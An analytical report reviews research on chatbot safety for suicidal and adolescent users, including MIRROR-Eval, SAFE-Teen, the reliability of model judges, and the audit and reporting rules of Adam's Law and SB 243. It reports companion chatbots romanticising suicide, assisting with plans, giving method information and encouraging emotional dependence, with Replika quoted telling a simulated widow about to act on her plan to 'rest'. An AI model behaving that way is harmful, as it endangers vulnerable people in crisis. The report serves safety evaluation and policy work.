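*Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* (Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 companion chatbots and 10 general assistants. One researcher posed as an adolescent in trouble and had three conversations with each chatbot, one about each of suicidal thoughts, a sexual assault and substance use. Two paediatricians then graded the 75 transcripts without knowing which chatbot had produced them. They judged 25 of the 30 conversations with general assistants appropriate, but only 10 of the 45 with companions. JCOTS cites these figures.

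General assistants referred the adolescent to a specific resource in 73% of conversations, compared with 11% for companions. The companions also did worse on empathy, which is supposed to be their strength. They got the top rating in 42% of conversations, compared with 93% for the assistants. All ten assistants had a published policy on self-harm content, but only seven of the companions did.

Three conversations per chatbot are too few to rank products. A newer test, MIRROR-Eval, covers fewer products in much more depth. Liao, Lim and colleagues published it in October 2026 in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*. All but one of them work for Singapore's media and technology regulator.

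The researchers wrote six fictional users, ranging from a 13-year-old girl to a 68-year-old widow. Each had two versions, one with passive suicidal thoughts (ideation) and one with an explicit plan (planning). A language model played these users in 20-turn conversations with the public versions of six products. The researchers tested three Character.AI characters and one configuration of each other product, for a total of eight configurations. They ran ten conversations for each combination, or 8 × 6 × 2 × 10 = 960 conversations.

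Another model, GPT-5.4, then checked every reply for nine kinds of harmful behaviour, such as shaming the user, agreeing that life is hopeless or presenting the chatbot as better than human company. One reply could be counted more than once. The companion configurations averaged 15.1 harmful behaviours per conversation, compared with 5.0 for the general models.

| Product | Harmful behaviours per conversation, ideation | Harmful behaviours per conversation, planning | Conversations with five or more |
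|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" | 15 | 20 | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" | 11 | 21 | 85.0% |
| Character.AI, "Therapist" | 12 | 18 | 92.5% |
| Replika | 6 | 18 | 76.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 9 | 15 | 82.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5 | 4 | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 | 1 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Under 2 | Under 2 | 10.0% |

The two averages hide large differences between products. Grok 4.3 behaved much like a companion product, and without it the general models average fewer than three harmful behaviours. The companion average covers products from only two companies, and one of the characters is a bully by design. Parents and regulators would learn more from the scores of individual products than from the category averages.

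The companions performed worse when the danger increased. At the planning stage, 170 of their 240 conversations included at least one reply that romanticised suicide, helped with the plan or gave information about methods. They made a crisis referral in only 18% of these conversations, compared with 97% for the general models. When the simulated widow said she was about to carry out her plan, Replika replied "Rest when you're ready", as if she were going to bed.

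Recognising the risk did not guarantee a safe reply. Grok fully recognised the risk in 85% of its conversations but still produced five or more harmful behaviours in 82.5% of them. Improving crisis detection alone may therefore do little to make a chatbot's replies safer.

Liao and colleagues caution that the test itself may cause some of the difference between the stages. The grading model may detect harm more readily when the user is explicit, and the simulated user may also behave differently.

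### Telling a model that the user is a teenager

Once an operator knows a user is a teenager, the easiest safeguard is to tell the model so in its system prompt. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this in November 2026 with 18 models and 32,555 simulated conversations. In about half of the conversations, a system prompt gave the user's age as 13 to 17 and told the model to put safety first, encourage support from trusted people, avoid romance and emotional dependence, and direct anyone in immediate danger to emergency help.

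Clinicians wrote 106 scenarios, and the team expanded them into 983 versions. Across versions, the same teenager might disclose more or less, accept or decline help, or push back when the model refused a request. The models' replies had to meet up to 22 safety criteria, depending on what came up in the conversation.

The prompt reduced the failure rate from 43.3% to 24.9%, and every model improved. With the prompt, the rates ranged from 7.5% for one version of Muse Spark 1.3 to 43.6% for Gemini 3.6 Flash. The scoring was strict, because a model failed a criterion in a scenario if it failed in any version of that scenario. The test can't separate the effect of knowing the user's age from the effect of the other instructions.

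| What the model had to do | Failure rate without the prompt | Failure rate with the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid encouraging emotional dependence | 54% | 15% |
| Avoid a romantic or sexual relationship | 26% | 5% |
| Avoid helping with dangerous substance use | 56% | 22% |
| Respond to indirect signs of suicide risk | 52% | 52% |
| Check on the user after recent self-harm | About 75% | About 75% |

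The prompt worked best where it named a behaviour to avoid. It did not help a model notice that a teenager was hinting at suicide or ask about injuries after self-harm. Even on emotional dependence, many replies improved only from failing to partly adequate, and the share that fully met the criterion rose from about 4% to 18%.

The models also broke the rule against diagnosing mental illness more often when the simulated teenager pushed back on a refusal. The failure rate rose by 11.8 percentage points without the prompt and by 9.9 with it. A test that stopped at the first refusal would have missed this increase, and a test of only first replies would miss what chatbots do after a user declines a referral.

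Nine of the models save the reasoning they write before replying, which gives some idea of why they fail. Replies failed 66% of the time when the reasoning missed a risk, 58% when it noted the risk but did not plan every step the situation called for, and 14% when it did both, although the last group may have been easier cases. Models that deliberately skipped a step almost always did so because the teenager had refused help.

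Mock and colleagues tested the models directly, not the apps built on them, and included no companion products, so their results are most relevant to general assistants.

### Simulated users and model judges

Researchers use simulated users because it would be wrong to expose suicidal children to a chatbot to see whether it harms them. They use models to judge the transcripts because 32,555 are too many for people to read. Both the simulated users and the model judges need to be checked against people.

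Researchers usually check a judge by having clinicians grade some of the same conversations. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) did this with 90 conversations for a test called VERA-MH. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) collected 488 ratings for its own test. Two of the three studies measure agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. The third uses a correlation, so its figures are not directly comparable.

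| Study | Who checked the judge | Agreement among clinicians | Agreement between judge and clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mock and colleagues | 10 clinicians, 30 conversations | Alpha 0.55 | Alpha 0.63 |
| Bentley and colleagues | 6 clinicians, 90 conversations | Alpha 0.77 | Alpha 0.81 |
| Weilnhammer and colleagues | 27 clinicians, 488 ratings | Correlation 0.41 | Correlation 0.49 |
| Liao and colleagues | Nobody, as far as they report | Not reported | Not reported |

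The judges agree with clinicians about as well as clinicians agree with one another, but clinicians' ratings are an imperfect standard. In Bentley and colleagues' study, the most common disagreement was between a clinician who called a chatbot's behaviour best practice and another who saw a high potential for harm. The study's judges also missed between 15% and 23% of the behaviour that most clinicians had put in the most harmful category. The clinicians worked for Spring Health, the company that developed the test.

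Mock and colleagues report that their judge matched the majority of clinicians 91% of the time, but most of those ratings were about whether a criterion applied to the conversation. Just 58 tested how the judge graded a reply, which is weak support for using it to grade more than 32,000 conversations.

Six experts reviewed MIRROR-Eval's definitions of the harmful behaviours, but Liao and colleagues do not report that any clinician checked the judge's marks. Two of the six disagreed with the definition of "substituting professional care", the behaviour that rose most among companions at the planning stage. The team revised its definitions afterwards. GPT-5.4 also graded GPT-5.5, a model from the same company, which could bias the marks. MIRROR-Eval needs a check like the one Weilnhammer and colleagues ran, in which they repeated part of their test with another company's model as simulated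 user and judge, and the chatbot with the best score kept its lead.

Models used as judges may also overrate warm replies. Zuromski and colleagues describe research in which chatbots rated possible replies to suicidal people and scored warm but clinically inappropriate ones higher than experts did. Detailed criteria should reduce this problem, but it is especially concerning for companion chatbots because some of Replika's worst replies were also affectionate.

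The simulated users vary in quality. Clinicians found Mock and colleagues' simulated teenagers very or mostly realistic, but no teenager checked them. In Bentley and colleagues' study, clinicians rated the simulated users' communication 2.9 out of 5 on average and noticed that the users repeated themselves. Those users matched the intended level of openness only 37% of the time, which is a serious flaw because people who say little about their suicidal thoughts are the hardest for a chatbot to recognise.

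### What simulated tests cannot show

A simulated test does not measure how often real users come to harm. Weilnhammer and colleagues describe their results as a "risk floor", or minimum level of risk. That seems too strong, because they instructed their simulated users to provoke unsafe replies, and most people are not trying to make a chatbot fail. But a 20-turn conversation also cannot reproduce a relationship of several months, in which the chatbot may remember and repeat a harmful idea. The test could therefore overestimate or underestimate the risk to real users.

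Tests of a model alone also leave out the rest of the product, such as its system prompt, memory, helpline banners and human reviewers. MIRROR-Eval covers some of these parts by using the public apps, but its simulated users had no parents, so it could not test parental alerts.

Small samples can miss rare failures. If a chatbot gets through 10 test conversations without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 300 conversations without a failure, it could still be as high as 1%. Ruling out a rate above one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 conversations without a failure. Even at that rate, a product with hundreds of millions of users could harm many people.

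The results also go out of date. Liao and colleagues tested products between May and July 2026, and companies have since replaced several of the models. Publishing a test also lets developers train for it. Zuromski and colleagues note that the latest models get nearly perfect scores on some existing tests, which can then no longer be used to compare good models. Keeping some scenarios secret would help.

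A different weakness of companies' own tests is that the company chooses both the questions and the pass mark. Saltz and Leibowicz report that participants in a workshop with AI companies, clinicians and people who had been suicidal broadly agreed that this was not good enough. Participants also suggested that a trusted third party could hold sensitive conversation data and let researchers study it.

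### Risk assessments, audits and reports

From 1 July 2027, Adam's Law will require operators that admit children to document a risk assessment for any new or substantially modified chatbot. According to the text on GovBuddy, the assessment must summarise the results of any tests for each covered harm and cite the public benchmarks and research the operator consulted. An operator that relied only on public benchmarks must explain why it did no other testing. Operators must also document the measures they take against the risks they find.

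The law does not set a minimum score for chatbots. The operator does not have to publish the assessment or send it to the state, but it must publish a general description of its safety measures. A chatbot already on the market does not need an assessment until the operator changes it substantially, though most products change often.

Large operators must have an independent audit by 2029 and every two years after that. The auditor reports "whether the operator has established and adhered to policies and practices" that the law requires, and describes any important lapses. The operator pays for the audit and must give the auditor the relevant documents, including records of how it tested its safeguards. The state's attorney general gets a summary and can ask for the full report only "for cause". The public gets a less detailed summary.

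Lawmakers wrote two versions of the audit section of Adam's Law, and which one applies depends on whether a separate bill, AB 1405, takes effect. If AB 1405 does not, the law forbids payment that depends on the audit's result and requires the lead auditor to certify the results under penalty of perjury. The other version omits both rules, presumably because AB 1405 was meant to govern auditors.

From July 2027, operators must also let third parties, such as teachers or researchers, report incidents that put children at risk. The attorney general must open a complaints channel by 1 January 2028. But operators do not have to answer incident reports by a deadline, publish them or forward them to the state, so the state and the public could remain unaware of a pattern of similar incidents.

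By the same date, operators must test whether real children and parents can find and use the safety features. This is the only test in the law that requires human participants. It could show, for example, that parents never find the setting that links their account to a child's.

From July 2027, SB 243 requires operators to submit annual reports that cover adult users as well as children. Each report must give the number of crisis referrals in the previous calendar year and describe the operator's protocols for suicidal ideation. The Office of Suicide Prevention will publish the data.

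The number of referrals is a poor measure of safety. Suppose two operators each have 1,000 users in crisis. The first shows one referral each to 900 of them, and the second shows ten referrals each to 300. The second operator reports more than three times as many referrals (3,000 against 900), although it reached a third as many people. An increase from one year to the next could also come from more users, more distress, a more sensitive detector or more repetition. The figures would be much more useful if operators also reported how many users they flagged, how many saw a referral, and how many followed it.

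### What an audit could miss

An auditor who checks policies and procedures can approve a dangerous product in good faith. Suppose the maker of a companion chatbot called Sam has a written crisis protocol, trained staff and records of 500 test conversations. In every test the user plainly says that they want to die, and Sam refers them to a helpline 99% of the time. Sam would pass the audit, but none of the tests involves a teenager who only hints at suicide or argues with a refusal. SAFE-Teen found many of the failures in conversations like these.

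An auditor could find these problems by using test accounts to chat with the public product and by reading a random sample of real conversations with the names removed. Adam's Law does not clearly require either method. It gives auditors access to the documentation they reasonably need, but an operator might argue that this excludes users' chats.

A company may replace its model several times in the two years between audits, but it needs an early audit only if its own risk assessment shows that a substantial change increases the risk to children. A weak assessment could therefore let the company avoid the audit that would have exposed the weakness.

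Some of the riskiest products may not be audited. The exemption for operators with under $500 million in annual revenue probably covers most makers of companion apps until 2032. The audit duty also seems to apply only to operators that admit children. A romantic companion app that bars them must check ages, but no auditor has to find out how many children get past the check. Families cannot sue over a missing audit or a poor risk assessment, so enforcement depends on public prosecutors.

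### Why so little is known about outcomes

Zuromski and colleagues found no study that had followed young chatbot users over time to see how the conversations affected their suicide risk, their search for help or their treatment. Part of the reason is that operators have the conversations but rarely learn what happened to users afterward, while hospitals and crisis lines know who came to them but not what a chatbot had told those people.

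Operators tend to introduce a safeguard for all users at once. If suicide attempts then fall, nobody can tell whether the safeguard, a new model or something unrelated was responsible.

Zuromski and colleagues suggest giving high-risk teenagers, such as patients from a psychiatric ward, short surveys several times a day about their mood, suicidal thoughts and whom they have turned to. Participants could also download their chats and share them with researchers, or use a version of the model run by the researchers. Downloading chats is a burden on participants, and a research version may not behave like the app they normally use.

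Such a study could show whether suicidal thoughts tend to rise or fall after a chat. It would have trouble separating cause from effect, because people may turn to a chatbot when they already feel worse. A randomised trial would solve this problem by randomly assigning who gets a safeguard.

### How many people a trial would need

Suicide attempts are rare, so even a large trial may contain too few to show whether a safeguard prevents them. Suppose that 1% of users attempt suicide in a year and that a safeguard would reduce this to 0.8%. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (80% power) and accept a 5% risk of a false positive. The number of people they need in each group is then approximately

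n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the rates without and with the safeguard. For a fall from 1% to 0.8%, the part in square brackets is about 0.0178 and the squared difference is 0.000004, which gives about 35,000 people per group. They would make roughly 350 attempts in one group and 280 in the other. The table applies the formula to other outcomes, using hypothetical effects.

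| Outcome | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death by suicide within a year, at the average American rate | 14 per 100,000 | 11.2 per 100,000 | 2.5 million |
| Suicide attempt within a year | 1% | 0.8% | 35,000 |
| Suicide attempt within a year, among people at high risk | 10% | 8% | 3,200 |
| Contact with a helpline | 5% | 7% | 2,200 |

A trial needs far fewer participants if it recruits people at high risk, which is a good reason to start with patients who have recently been in hospital. But the results might not apply to the average user.

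Trials must also enrol more people to make up for those who stop answering surveys. In the Koko trial of crisis referrals, only 41% of users answered the follow-up a few hours later. At that rate, a trial measuring suicide attempts would need to enrol about 85,000 people per group, and a follow-up after a year would probably lose even more participants.

A large operator could still find enough participants. A trial with two groups of 35,000 people would include about one in 17,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users. Finding out whether they attempted suicide is harder because it requires surveys or permission to consult their medical records.

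### Whether such trials are ethical

Researchers can test safeguards by comparing two reasonable designs when nobody knows which is better. It would be wrong to withhold crisis referrals from half of all suicidal users to compare death rates, but a trial could give every participant a referral and also ask half of them what makes calling difficult. Another trial could compare pausing the chat with continuing it on a narrow topic. An operator that plans to introduce a new safeguard anyway could give it to randomly chosen users first and to everyone else a few months later.

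Consent is harder to obtain, because someone in the middle of a crisis can't be expected to read a consent form. An operator would have to ask users in advance, at a calmer time. Children would normally also need a parent's permission, which would exclude many teenagers who hide their distress from their parents. Those teenagers are among the users who most need safeguards.

In a trial of a safeguard, researchers who ask participants about suicide must be ready to help those who are in danger. That help could prevent attempts in both groups, making the safeguard's effect harder to detect. An independent board should watch the results as they come in and stop the trial if one group is clearly doing worse.

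Not running a trial also has risks. Operators already choose between untested designs for millions of users without telling them that nobody knows which design is safer. Zuromski and colleagues therefore call studies of real outcomes both an ethical and a scientific priority. A trial with consent and supervision seems easier to defend than an uncontrolled change to the whole product.

### The value of intermediate measures

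Researchers can learn sooner, and with fewer people, by measuring something that should come before a better outcome. For example, they can measure whether users contacted a helpline or confided in someone they trust, and how strong their suicidal intent was a few hours later.

Intermediate measures, such as contact with a helpline, can mislead if they are only loosely connected to safety. Suppose that a safeguard raises the share of users who contact a helpline from 5% to 7%, and that contact reduces a person's risk of a suicide attempt by a quarter, from 1% to 0.75%. The two extra contacts per 100 users would then prevent only about five attempts per 100,000 users. A trial would need about 62 million people per group to detect that difference in attempts. A safeguard could therefore clearly improve the intermediate measure while making users only slightly safer, although preventing five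 attempts per 100,000 users would still be worthwhile if the safeguard costs little and does no harm.

Contact with a helpline is a better measure than the number of referrals shown, because it requires the user to act. Zuromski and colleagues suggest that operators work with crisis services to find out how many referred users get in touch. A crisis service could give each chatbot its own number or code and report only the totals, so that the operator would not learn who had called.

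User satisfaction is a less reliable measure. Zuromski and colleagues warn that a chatbot that feels helpful may lead someone to put off seeing a doctor. Lonely people may also give high ratings to a companion that keeps them away from their friends. Time spent in the app is even less reliable, because it increases both when a chatbot helps and when it makes leaving difficult.

Trials should also count the harm a safeguard does, including false alarms, alerts that reach an abusive parent and users who stop mentioning suicide. If disclosures fall by a third after an operator introduces parental alerts, teenagers may be feeling better or may have learned to keep quiet. An anonymous survey about suicidal thoughts, conducted outside the app, could help researchers tell the difference.
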